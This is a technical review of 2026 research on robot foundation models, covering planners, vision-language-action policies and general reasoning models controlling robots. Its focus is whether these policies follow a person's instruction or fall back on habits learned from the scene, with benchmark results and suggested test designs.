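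Google DeepMind released a new generation of its Gemini Robotics models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, recognize more precisely when a step begins and ends, and coordinate several robots. The vision-language-action model (VLA) now controls a humanoid's legs as well as its arms. When told to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf, a robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. A third model runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The announcement gives no success rates for any of the three models.

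### Thirty rented homes

*Helix*, from the robot company Figure, describes a design in which a slow model interprets the scene and the request, and a fast policy issues movements 200 times a second. The slow model sends the fast one a learned list of numbers instead of a sentence. The list can carry details that are hard to put into words, but people can't read it to check which step the slow model chose.

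On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive announced a test of a newer system, Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026) wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots did chores there without any new training. The results come from Figure's own write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Nobody has independently reviewed them, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes.

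According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index, the company's own collection of data on human behaviour. Its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a model pretrained on web images and text. Леви reports in Kommersant's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people contribute to Index each week, recording everyday activities with a smartphone app and wearable cameras.

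Figure then fine-tuned the model on three chores, using data from places other than the test homes. It also kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of that data. An AI model checked for overlaps, and people reviewed its findings. Figure set the rules for success before the trials began:

| Chore | What counts as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | One minute per toy |
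| Fold towels | The four corners of each towel meet to within an inch | Three minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | The pillows and both top corners of the duvet reach the top third of the bed, and the cloth is smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Partial success earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure also fine-tuned an identical network on the same chore data without the Index pretraining, and that version completed 9%. The graders didn't know which version they were watching.

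Scoring whole chores makes differences between policies look larger than scoring single steps. Suppose tidying means 14 independent attempts to put a toy in a basket. A robot that succeeds with 84% of the toys would finish the whole job 9% of the time, since 0.84¹⁴ ≈ 0.09. One that succeeds with 96% would finish it 56% of the time. These aren't Figure's measurements, but they illustrate how a modest gain per step can produce a sixfold gain per chore. For the same reason, π0.5's 83% on cleaning tasks doesn't mean it is better than Helix 2.5, because the 83% is an average over steps. A chore with five such steps would succeed only about 39% of the time.

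If Figure's numbers hold up, the experiment shows that pretraining on human behaviour helps. It doesn't compare that pretraining with pretraining on web images and text, because the other version had no pretraining. Physical Intelligence has evidence on why recordings of people might help a robot. Without pretraining, its VLA represented human and robot recordings in separate groups. As the pretraining became more varied, the two groups overlapped more, and the model did better on tests of generalization. This is a correlation, so the overlap may not have caused the improvement.

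The trials are also weak evidence of whether the robot follows instructions, because Figure specified each of the three chores through fine-tuning data. A robot that had learned to put every loose object on the floor into the basket could have passed the tidying test as easily as one that had learned to collect toys. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved.

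### GPT-6 Astra with a library of skills

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, returned to SayCan's list of skills with a much stronger planner to ask whether a robot still needs a VLA between the planner and the movements. They connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot through skills for walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. Astra chooses the skill and its target, unlike the reasoning models that output the arm's poses themselves. Each skill returns its result, so Astra can change its plan when one fails.

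The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen at Astra's direction and records images and laser measurements. Astra uses these to build a simulated copy of the room, which helps it reason about things that are out of view. In one test, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out "the bad carton", without saying where the medicine was. The robot found the right drawer in its stored images, opened it, handed over the medicine and then threw away the carton. In the other test, it gathered coffee bags on a kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice.

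Astra selects the object in the camera image and passes it to the picking skill, so the skill doesn't have to interpret a name and has less opportunity to pick the scene's usual target instead. However, the robot can only do what its skill library covers, and two recorded chores don't show how often the system succeeds.

A planner can also call on a learned policy to carry out individual skills. Tsagkas and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to control their policy w²VLA, which takes the names of a skill and an object. They gave Gemini a photograph of a table, a list of seven skills and a request to clean up, putting produce on the blue plate and the contents of the mug into the bowl. Gemini identified the banana, the carrot and the red pepper as produce and wrote steps to put each on the plate. It then chose to lift the mug by its handle before pouring.

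Because the list of skills is fixed, software can reject an unknown skill before the robot moves. A wrong object name is harder to catch, since the policy will still search for something that matches it. A good plan can also fail because the policy can't carry out a step, as when π0.5 failed to rotate a banana after learning to rotate a carrot.

### When the policy doesn't act on the plan

In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots to measure how well low-level policies respond to a planner's corrections. A reasoning model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, watched the robot and compared its actions with the user's request after each of the first three chunks of movement and then after every fourth chunk. The model rewrote indirect requests as direct instructions, for example changing "the stove needs to be on now" to "turn on the stove". When the robot was doing something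 other than what the user asked, the model wrote the correct instruction.

They tested two world-action models, Cosmos Policy and a further-trained version of FastWAM, on LIBERO tasks. The table gives each model's percentage success rate on the task the user wanted, without and with the reasoning model.

| Problem | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|
| User words the request indirectly | 51 / 73 | 76 / 90 |
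| User changes the task after three chunks | 7 / 91 | 20 / 100 |
| User changes the object after three chunks | 71 / 100 | 47 / 100 |
| Robot receives the wrong task | 0 / 96 | 0 / 100 |
| Robot receives the wrong object | 53 / 98 | 44 / 98 |

Rewriting requests worked without further training of the policies, so the planner can translate a person's wording into wording the policy knows. The drop in performance with indirect wording also suggests that paraphrases are a real difficulty for the policies. LIBERO-PRO couldn't show this because its test of reworded instructions was faulty.

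When the user changed the task after three chunks, the policies received the right instruction but rarely completed it, because they had learned to begin each task from its usual starting positions and not from the middle of another task. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the robot first undo its movements by running its past commands in reverse order and in the opposite direction, with the gripper open. The robot then followed the new instruction. Success rose to 91% and 100%, which shows that the policies could interpret the instruction and had the skill to carry it out.

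In the last row of the table, the robot was told to fetch the wrong object, and only the reasoning model had information about what the user wanted. A policy that followed its instruction would never have succeeded without help, but the two policies fetched the right object in 53% and 44% of trials, so they must have disregarded the instruction in those trials. The scene probably determined which object they fetched, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement tests.

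If so, the 98% success with the reasoning model is less impressive than it looks, because the corrected instruction probably named the object that the policy usually fetched in that scene anyway. A planner also has to be able to direct the policy to a different object, but the original FastWAM almost never went for one in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

A planner may also give a policy advice that isn't a task, such as "push right, slightly". Zhang and colleagues tested such advice by adding a small, unknown error to every movement command, which pulled the arm off course. The reasoning model could estimate the error by comparing the commands with the arm's actual movement. But when the researchers added its advice to the instruction for the policy, FastWAM, success fell from 42% to 16% under an error that varied between trials. FastWAM reacted to the presence of extra text and moved the same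 way even when the advice was reversed.

They then trained the part of FastWAM that produces movements to use the advice, which the policy received separately from the instruction. The training examples paired the advice with movements corrected for the error. With fewer training examples, success under the varying error reached 56%. They next paired the same situations with different advice and movements to match, and success rose to 80%.

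This supports Xu and colleagues' argument that training only rewards a policy for reading the text when the scene doesn't already predict the movement. Robot builders could apply this to a planner's ordinary steps by recording several different steps from the same starting scene.

The extra supervision has drawbacks. The robot held still for about eight seconds during each call to the reasoning model. FastWAM's success rate with no added error fell from 96% to 89% after the training, and the reasoning model sometimes produced false error reports.

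### When the planner misunderstands the person

In the RoboThink tests, the reasoning model received the user's true request, so it didn't have to guess what the user meant. Real requests often need interpretation. A person who asks a robot to throw away cartons that have gone bad expects it to check the date or look for other signs, and perhaps to ask when it can't tell. If the planner wrongly decides that a fresh carton is spoiled, a more reliable low-level policy is more likely to succeed in throwing it away.

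A planner can reduce the risk by recognizing when it doesn't know enough. Google DeepMind's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests part of this ability. According to Parada, it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help won't prevent mistakes that the planner makes confidently.

Written steps let researchers tell a planner's mistakes from a policy's. Suppose a person asks for milk and the robot brings juice. If the planner wrote "pick up the juice", it got the request wrong or mistook the juice for the milk. If it wrote "pick up the milk", the policy either failed to recognize the milk or didn't act on the instruction. Researchers could record the request, the written step and the first object the gripper reaches for in every trial. π0.5's separate rates for following instructions and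 completing tasks already provide part of this information, but they don't show what the robot did when it failed to follow an instruction.

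## General reasoning models that control the robot directly

HomeBody used GPT-6 Astra to choose from a library of prepared skills. Since September 2026, researchers have also let Astra and similar models choose the arm's movements directly, without a skill library or a VLA. These models can attempt a task without demonstrations of it, so testing them helps show whether VLAs ignore instructions because of the pretrained model they start from or the demonstrations used to fine-tune them.

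### From camera image to gripper pose

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, describe a simple version of the control loop:

1. The model receives the instruction, the camera images and the current position of each arm. A written prompt explains the robot's coordinates and cameras.
2. It reasons in text about the scene and what to do next.
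3. It outputs a change in the gripper's pose, such as lowering the right gripper by 5 cm and closing it.
4. Standard software, called inverse kinematics, works out the joint angles for that pose, and the robot's controller moves the arm there and stops.
5. The model receives new images, keeps the earlier rounds in its input, and decides again.

During training, an attempt took about 20 rounds on average. The model gets new images after every move, so it can detect a missed grasp and try again.

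General models and VLAs such as RT-2 can both write movements as text, but they choose those movements differently. A VLA learns from demonstrations which movements go with which scene and instruction, while a general model has to work out from the instruction and images where the gripper should go. The general model also leaves joint control to the robot's own software, so Tang and colleagues could move their model to another robot by changing the prompt.

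### Astra on RoboDojo and RoboLab

General models were poor at controlling robots directly until recently. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, the best one in Anthropic's July 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of LIBERO tasks, while MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86%.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, using three camera views and at most 100 decisions per attempt. Astra's average success rate over 2,100 attempts was 22.48%, higher than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard of 10 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same interface, so the interface alone doesn't explain Astra's result. The table compares Astra's success rates (%) with those of DM0.5, the best public policy at the time.

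| Category | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long-Horizon | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |

The Open category is the most relevant to goals. According to *RoboDojo*, tasks in this category have new specifications but require skills that appear in the training data in other contexts. A policy that has the skills but can't direct them to a new goal would do badly on these tasks, as DM0.5 did.

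Astra's failures were often physical. In one task, the robot had to match a tile to the one an opponent had played. Astra picked out the right tile in at least one attempt but never completed the task, while the best public policy succeeded 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether such failures came from poor physical knowledge, poor perception or the interface.

Unlike the public policies, Astra also received a description of each task and its scoring stages, based on the benchmark's wiki. Some of its lead on new task specifications may therefore come from better instructions.

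In 340 matched comparisons, giving Astra a demonstration of the task from a different layout didn't raise its average success. *VICTR* (2026) reports a small test on a real two-armed robot in which demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. In that test, Astra planned well but had trouble choosing grasps to suit an object's shape.

Astra led RoboDojo only briefly, and the benchmark now ranks robot agents like it in a separate track. Astra's results also depend on the software around it. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that on the task "stack blocks by language", Astra scored 40% when it controlled the robot directly and 100% with a software layer called PyRUA-Lean. The 40% score was still the best public entry on 9 October. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) combines Astra with π0.5. In 50 attempts, π0.5 supplied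 85.6% of the control steps, and Astra supplied or corrected the rest.

On NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab-120, agents built on language models held the first two places in November 2026. AMP1 scored 86.0% and SenseNova-RoboRSI 57.1%, ahead of the robot policies Lakeside (51.0%) and π0.5 (28.0%). The leaderboard has no entry under Astra's name, and submissions are paused. The most comparable figure for Astra is 72.2%, on a version of RoboLab-120 adapted for a two-armed robot.

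### Knowing the task without the skill

That figure comes from *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), which also tested a much smaller open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers' software outlines the objects in view and measures their positions. Qwen's plans named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but it completed only 8.3% of the tasks. Of its movement commands, 36% were correct. The rest specified impossible poses, missed the object, or did something pointless, such as making a carrying motion with an empty gripper.

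The researchers then trained the model in simulation on 40 simple tasks, none of them from RoboLab-120. Its success on the two-armed version of RoboLab-120 rose to 74.0%, and 85% of its movement commands were correct. The model chose the same target, destination and order before and after this training in more than 90% of scenes, so training had mostly changed how it moved the arm.

MolmoAct2, a newer VLA, had the opposite problem on a real robot. It put a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all three trials. When the researchers asked it to put the cube *behind* the bowl, it failed all three times and often put the cube in the bowl anyway. Three trials is a small sample, but the robot clearly had the skill to move the cube.

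### Training by trial and error

Tang and colleagues, a team led from MIT, tried to teach an open model to control a robot without software that finds objects for it. They trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation and without demonstrations. Each attempt earned a reward R of 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 if it didn't. The model made eight attempts at each task from the same starting scene, and training compared them using a number called the advantage:

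advantage of attempt i = (R_i − average R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

The average and standard deviation are over the eight attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.38 and the single failure −2.65. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt, both reasoning and movement commands, more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

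If all eight attempts fail, they all have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore began training on LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites, where the untrained model succeeded about 2% of the time. After this stage, success on the Long suite had risen from 0.4% to 39.0% without practice on it, so they added that suite too. The table shows success rates (%) on LIBERO. Effort is a setting for how long a model reasons.

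| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on LIBERO | 85.8 | 97.0 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 26.0 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 82.6 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |

π0.5 is still the best on tasks it has practised. The trained Qwen's lower scores on Goal and Long don't necessarily mean that it misread the instruction. In 19% of its Goal attempts and 33% of its Long attempts, the record of earlier rounds filled the model's input limit before it finished.

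The ranking changed on LIBERO-PRO:

| Change | π0.5 | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Different look of the objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |

π0.5 did better when the practised movement still worked, and Qwen did better when the movement had to change.

The researchers trained the model further on two RoboDojo tasks, then tested it on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. The robot had to line up three blocks with a set square or lift one of ten objects, and the model had trained on both tasks in simulation. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, or 60%, compared with 7 for the version trained only on LIBERO and none for the untrained model. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. In half of the 12 failures, the model ran out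 of rounds. In the others, it knocked an object over, left the blocks crooked or let a tennis ball roll away. None of these failures involved lifting the wrong object.

The skills transferred less well to harder tasks. On the full RoboDojo benchmark, the final model succeeded in only 21 of 540 attempts, 15 of them on the two tasks it had trained on. More than two thirds of the attempts ended because the model reached its input limit. On RoboLab-120, where all the tasks were new to it, it succeeded in 37.3% of attempts, up from 5.4% before training.

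### Problems with the comparison

The gap between 57.4% and 0.75% probably overstates the trained Qwen's advantage over π0.5. Tang and colleagues took π0.5's LIBERO-PRO scores from the first version of Zhou and colleagues' paper, whose new-task test probably never gave π0.5 the new instruction. With the correct instruction, π0.5 scored 26% in the later re-evaluation. The trained Qwen almost certainly received the new instructions, because a model that followed the old ones would have failed nearly every time.

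Comparing 57% with 26% is therefore fairer, though the two scores still come from different research groups. The trained Qwen kept about 77% of its ordinary LIBERO score, and π0.5 kept about 27%. The scores for swapped positions don't have this problem.

Other flaws in benchmarks can put general models at a disadvantage. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that the success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it in about a quarter of the failed attempts by OpenRUA, another system in which a general model controls the robot. A VLA can learn an unstated condition from demonstrations, but a model that has only the instruction can't.

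Speed is the main practical obstacle. The trained Qwen needs about 4.3 seconds of reasoning per move even on a very fast chip, and occasionally more than half a minute. In Pikus and colleagues' real-robot tests, Astra took 19 seconds per round and 397 seconds per task. By comparison, π0 produces a second of movement in 73 milliseconds. When Tang and colleagues set their model to reason less, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. Pausing to reason also makes moving targets difficult, and Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts at a RoboDojo task that involves picking objects from a conveyor belt.

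### Pretraining or narrow imitation

Both π0.5 and the trained Qwen started from pretrained vision-language models, so pretraining alone can't explain why π0.5 so often ignores a new instruction. The untrained Qwen in Pikus and colleagues' tests could already identify the goal in almost every scene. A more likely cause is π0.5's later training on demonstrations in which the scene already determines the task.

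However, LIBERO's rewards leave the same ambiguity as its demonstrations, since a model that memorized a target for each scene in the Object suite would earn full reward. Training also compares eight attempts at the same instruction, so the comparison can't teach the model that a different instruction calls for a different action. The Goal suite does require using the instruction, but π0.5 was also trained on that suite.

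Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have preserved the model's existing ability to follow instructions, and probably didn't teach it. The model also showed no measurable loss on nine general tests of reasoning, coding and vision. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, in which the starting weights determine whatever the training data do not.

Imitation doesn't always destroy that ability either. Before reinforcement learning, Pikus and colleagues fine-tuned their model to imitate its own successful attempts at the 40 simple tasks. This alone raised its success on RoboLab-120's unfamiliar tasks from 8.3% to 58.3%. Those attempts included the model's written plans, so it practised connecting instructions to movements as well as making the movements.

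The trained Qwen also differs from π0.5 in other ways. It has 27 billion parameters instead of 3.3 billion, reasons before each move, and outputs poses without a separate action expert. To find out which difference matters, researchers could train four copies of one model on the same LIBERO scenes with the same interface, repeating each with several random seeds:

| Copy | Training | Instructions per scene |
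|---|---|---|
| A | Reinforcement learning | One |
| B | Imitating A's successful attempts, including the reasoning | One |
| C | Imitating only the movements from those attempts | One |
| D | Imitating only movements | Several |

They would then run all four copies and π0.5 on the same target-replacement test, check that each receives the new instruction, and record which object the gripper goes for. If only C went for the usual object, the cause would be imitation of movements from data with one instruction per scene. If D did too, the lack of reasoning would be a more likely cause. If all four copies went for the named object and π0.5 didn't, the cause would have to be something else about π0.5, such as its smaller backbone or its action expert.

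## What success on unseen objects shows about the learned goal

Developers often cite a pretrained agent's success rate on objects absent from its robot data as evidence that it generalizes. That rate measures whether the robot can recognize and handle something new, but it is weaker evidence about the robot's goal. If a toy octopus is the only thing on the table worth picking up, a policy that fetches the object named in the instruction will pick it up, and so will a policy that fetches whichever object looks most worth picking up.

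### Two goals with the same success rate

Call these two possibilities the instruction rule and the scene rule. Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should shift the odds between them:

odds after = odds before × P(result | instruction rule) / P(result | scene rule)

Suppose a person asks for the octopus, and under both rules the robot succeeds 90% of the time and fumbles the grasp otherwise. If it succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, that result has the same probability under each rule, 190 × 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.285. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds between the rules don't change. Running 200 trials instead of 20 wouldn't help distinguish them.

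The 18 successes on unseen objects are strong evidence of a general skill. A policy that can only handle objects from its demonstrations might succeed in 10% of these trials. The result favours either of the two rules over that policy by 9¹⁸ / 9² = 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion to one.

Now suppose a ketchup bottle sits beside the octopus, in a scene where the robot has always fetched the ketchup, and the robot is asked for the octopus. Suppose also that under the instruction rule, the gripper would go for the octopus 90% of the time, the ketchup 5% and neither 5%. Under the scene rule, it would go for the ketchup 90% of the time and the octopus 5%. Each trial in which the gripper goes for the ketchup multiplies the odds in favour of the scene rule by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so three such trials multiply them by 18³ = 5,832. Someone who initially thought the instruction rule ten times as likely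 should now favour the scene rule by about 583 to 1.

This calculation treats the trials as independent, but three attempts from almost the same starting position are closer to one attempt repeated. Testing three scenes therefore tells researchers more than testing one scene three times. Real policies can also mix the two rules, as π0.5 did when it went for the newly named object in 13% of simulated target-replacement trials. In that case, estimating how often the instruction determines the target is more useful than choosing one rule.

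The robot may also pick an unfamiliar object because it looks different from everything else. If the robot picks the octopus from among five familiar objects, a learned goal of "fetch the odd one out" would explain the result too. Asking for one of the familiar objects in the same scene would test that.

### Controls that a test needs

To distinguish a policy that follows the instruction from one that follows the scene, a test has to meet four conditions:

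- The alternative object is in view and within the arm's reach.
- The robot has the skill to handle it, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulated tests.
- The cues conflict, so the instruction calls for one object and the training data favour another.
- The researchers record which object the robot goes for, as well as whether it completes the task.

The last condition matters because a policy that can't grasp a milk carton and a policy that always fetches the ketchup will both fail when a person asks for milk. If each fails 95% of the time, five failures in a row don't change the odds between them. But suppose the records show that the robot put the ketchup in the basket all five times. If a policy that lacked the skill would do that in 5% of trials and a policy following the scene rule would do it in 90%, the odds shift toward the scene rule by a factor of 18⁵, or almost 1.9 million.

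*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) shows how the choice of measure affects a result. Its policy had learned to put a fruit named in the instruction on a plate. When the researchers named a different fruit in the scene, the policy competently reached for the original one in all ten attempts. They then restored the instruction and swapped the positions of the original fruit and another object. The policy grasped the right fruit in 3 of 18 attempts. Reaching for the wrong object and fumbling the right one both scored zero, so 3 of 18 is a lower bound on how often it followed the instruction.

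Even with these controls, the policy may be misusing the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene and asked for a different object. The table shows where each rule for choosing a target would send the gripper and which policies mostly behaved that way.

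| Rule | Objects swapped | New object requested | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the named object | Its new position | The new object | None |
| Go to the scene's usual place | The usual place | The usual place | OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA |
| Go where the named object stood in training | The usual place | The new object's training place | π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 |

Swapping the objects can't distinguish the last two rules, and neither can the second test if both places are the same. That may explain the apparent conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly went for the scene's original target. Allada and colleagues showed that the ten targets in LIBERO-Object start from only two spots on the table, so for many pairs of objects, the new object would have stood in training where the original target stands now.

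### Telling a robot what not to do

A prohibition tests whether a policy responds to the whole instruction or only to the task it mentions. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". They used a model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. At every step, they checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks, so they could record which task it did even when it was the wrong one. If it completed none, they counted a stall.

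With ordinary instructions, OpenVLA succeeded in 78% of 352 attempts, and every failure was a stall. With prohibitions, it did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts (79%) and stalled in the other 25. It stalled about as often without a prohibition, so the stalls are not good evidence that it was obeying. In 92 pairs of attempts with the same task and starting position, it did the task 76 times when told not to and 81 times when told to, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

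Srivastava and Aqlan then trained a probe to predict, from the network's internal values, which task the robot would end up doing. For images from a given task X, the probe gave X a probability of at least 0.73 in every layer up to layer 28 of 32, whether the instruction was "X", "please X" or "not X". When the instruction was for another task, the probability of X was at most 0.05. A separate probe detected the word "not" with perfect accuracy at layer 4 and 76% accuracy at layer 28, so the network had encoded the word, but it hardly changed the first probe's output. That output may largely reflect which task the instruction mentions, so it adds little to the behavioural result by itself.

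Editing the internal values is stronger evidence, because the researchers could see whether the robot then did something else. They measured how far an edit changed the first number in the movement that OpenVLA writes:

ρ = (LD − LD_c) / (LD_d − LD_c)

LD measures how strongly the network prefers the first number for task d to the one for task c. LD_c and LD_d are LD in unedited runs with the corresponding instruction. An edit with no effect scores 0, and one with the full effect of the other instruction scores 1. Copying in the values for the instruction's words scored 0.94 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 16. Copying in the values for the last token of the prompt scored 0.04 and 0.77 at those layers. Information about the task apparently moved from the instruction's words to the last token between layers 8 and 16.

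The researchers also ran the robot with different edits, which either added a fixed set of numbers computed from other episodes or copied values from a run with the other instruction.

| Edit | Attempts in which the robot switched tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed numbers added to the instruction's words, layer 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed numbers, or values copied once before the movement, layers 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
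| Values copied at every number of the movement, layer 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Values copied at every number of the movement, layer 24 | 15 of 18 |

A single edit at a later layer fails because OpenVLA outputs the movement one number at a time and can still use the unedited instruction for the later numbers. At layer 16, editing the last token of the prompt shifted the first number by 95% of the difference between the tasks but the other five by at most 4%.

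These results come from one model in one simulated scene, and the forbidden tasks were harmless. Most edits were tested in only 18 attempts across three pairs of tasks, so a result of 0 of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. None of the ten instructions in the fine-tuning data contained a negation. Srivastava and Aqlan call the behaviour goal misgeneralization. The structure fits, since "do the task that the instruction mentions" and "do what the instruction asks" called for the same behaviour throughout fine-tuning but call for different behaviour when the instruction contains "not". But the failure may also be one of language understanding, if the model never learned what "not" requires.

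The researchers also changed the instruction partway through 285 attempts. The robot followed the new instruction in 99, stalled in 163 and finished a wrong task in 23. Most of these failures look like a lack of skill in acting from an unfamiliar position. Similarly, in the *RoboThink* tests by Zhang and colleagues, policies rarely completed a changed task until the robot had undone its earlier movements.

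### Telling a robot how to do a task

A person can also ask for a task to be done in a particular way, such as gripping a knife by its handle. Success at the task doesn't show whether the policy responds to that part of the request. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) call such requests how-level instructions, and call those that specify the task what-level instructions.

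The researchers ran five VLAs in SIMPLER, a simulator with tasks for a WidowX robot arm, and collected the failed attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro watched each failure and wrote a correction, such as moving the gripper lower before closing it, and a reversed correction that advised the opposite. The researchers then repeated each failed attempt from the same starting position. The table shows how often each kind of repeat succeeded.

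| Policies | Failed attempts | New random seed, no advice | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Retrying without advice worked best, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the retries with corrective advice kept the random seed that had led to the failure. Comparing each correction with its reverse avoids this problem, and no model did significantly better with the right advice. In a check of 50 corrections, 44 matched what had gone wrong, so bad advice explains only part of the result.

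Like Lin and colleagues, Park and colleagues suspected that the problem was training data with only one instruction for each whole demonstration. They added 272,662 descriptions of individual movements to 43,771 demonstrations and trained the policies further. They then compared the robot's path under a correction with its path under the reversed correction. The policies trained with the descriptions moved further in the direction of the advice in about 84% of cases. Both the original policies and versions given the same extra training without the descriptions did so in about 53% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

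But the policies' success on the tasks didn't consistently improve, so the researchers built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark where the instruction contains information that the picture doesn't. In one task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies which side to approach from. Every policy that picked up the carrot went over the barrier. In two other tasks, the policies had to grasp a particular end of the carrot or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel. In successful attempts, the retrained policies followed these instructions 35% and 44% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from a policy that ignores them.

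These tasks don't clearly separate goal from skill. A policy that can only grasp the carrot by its orange end would also follow the instruction half the time, because half the instructions ask for that end. The added descriptions mostly concerned directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects. All the tests used one type of robot and short pick-and-place tasks.

### Whether a replayed movement counts as a goal

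A sceptic could say that these policies don't have goals. If the arm only repeats a practised movement, its failure in a new situation would be a lack of skill. Target replacement alone can't rule this out, because the scene and the arm's starting pose stay the same. A repeated movement would put the wrong object in the basket as competently as a policy that was aiming for that object.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, offer evidence for the sceptic. They recorded π0.5's internal values during one task and wrote them into the network during a different task in a new scene. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed the new scene. In a similar test on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. The arm released its grip at the recorded position in all 50 attempts, sometimes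 after picking up the wrong block and sometimes after closing on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies store movements tied to fixed places. But in the simulated tests, the researchers overwrote two of the last layers before the movement output, so the policy would probably follow the recorded path whatever goal it normally pursues. The experiment is better evidence that those layers encode places rather than objects.

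Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability that a policy is an agent with a goal rather than a device without one. In their gridworld, a policy trained with a fixed start and a fixed target square could fail in two ways. If it still went to the old square after the target moved, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. If it had memorized one path and moved randomly when the start changed, the probability was 0.07.

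Researchers could run a similar test on a robot by keeping the scene fixed and starting the arm from several places. Suppose a policy aiming for the usual spot would close its gripper there in 80% of trials, while a policy replaying a movement would do so in 10%. If the gripper closed at that spot from all four new starting places, the odds that the policy was aiming for the spot would rise by a factor of 8⁴ = 4,096. Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose and found much lower success, but a success rate doesn't show where the gripper went.

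*Seeing Is Not Reaching* gives a more direct answer for π0.5. The researchers found that after the requested object moved, the tokens for its name still attended to the object in its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the arm's movement. In one, the image features take in the object's name and then pass information to the action expert. In the other, the action expert reads the instruction directly. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the moved object.

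| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

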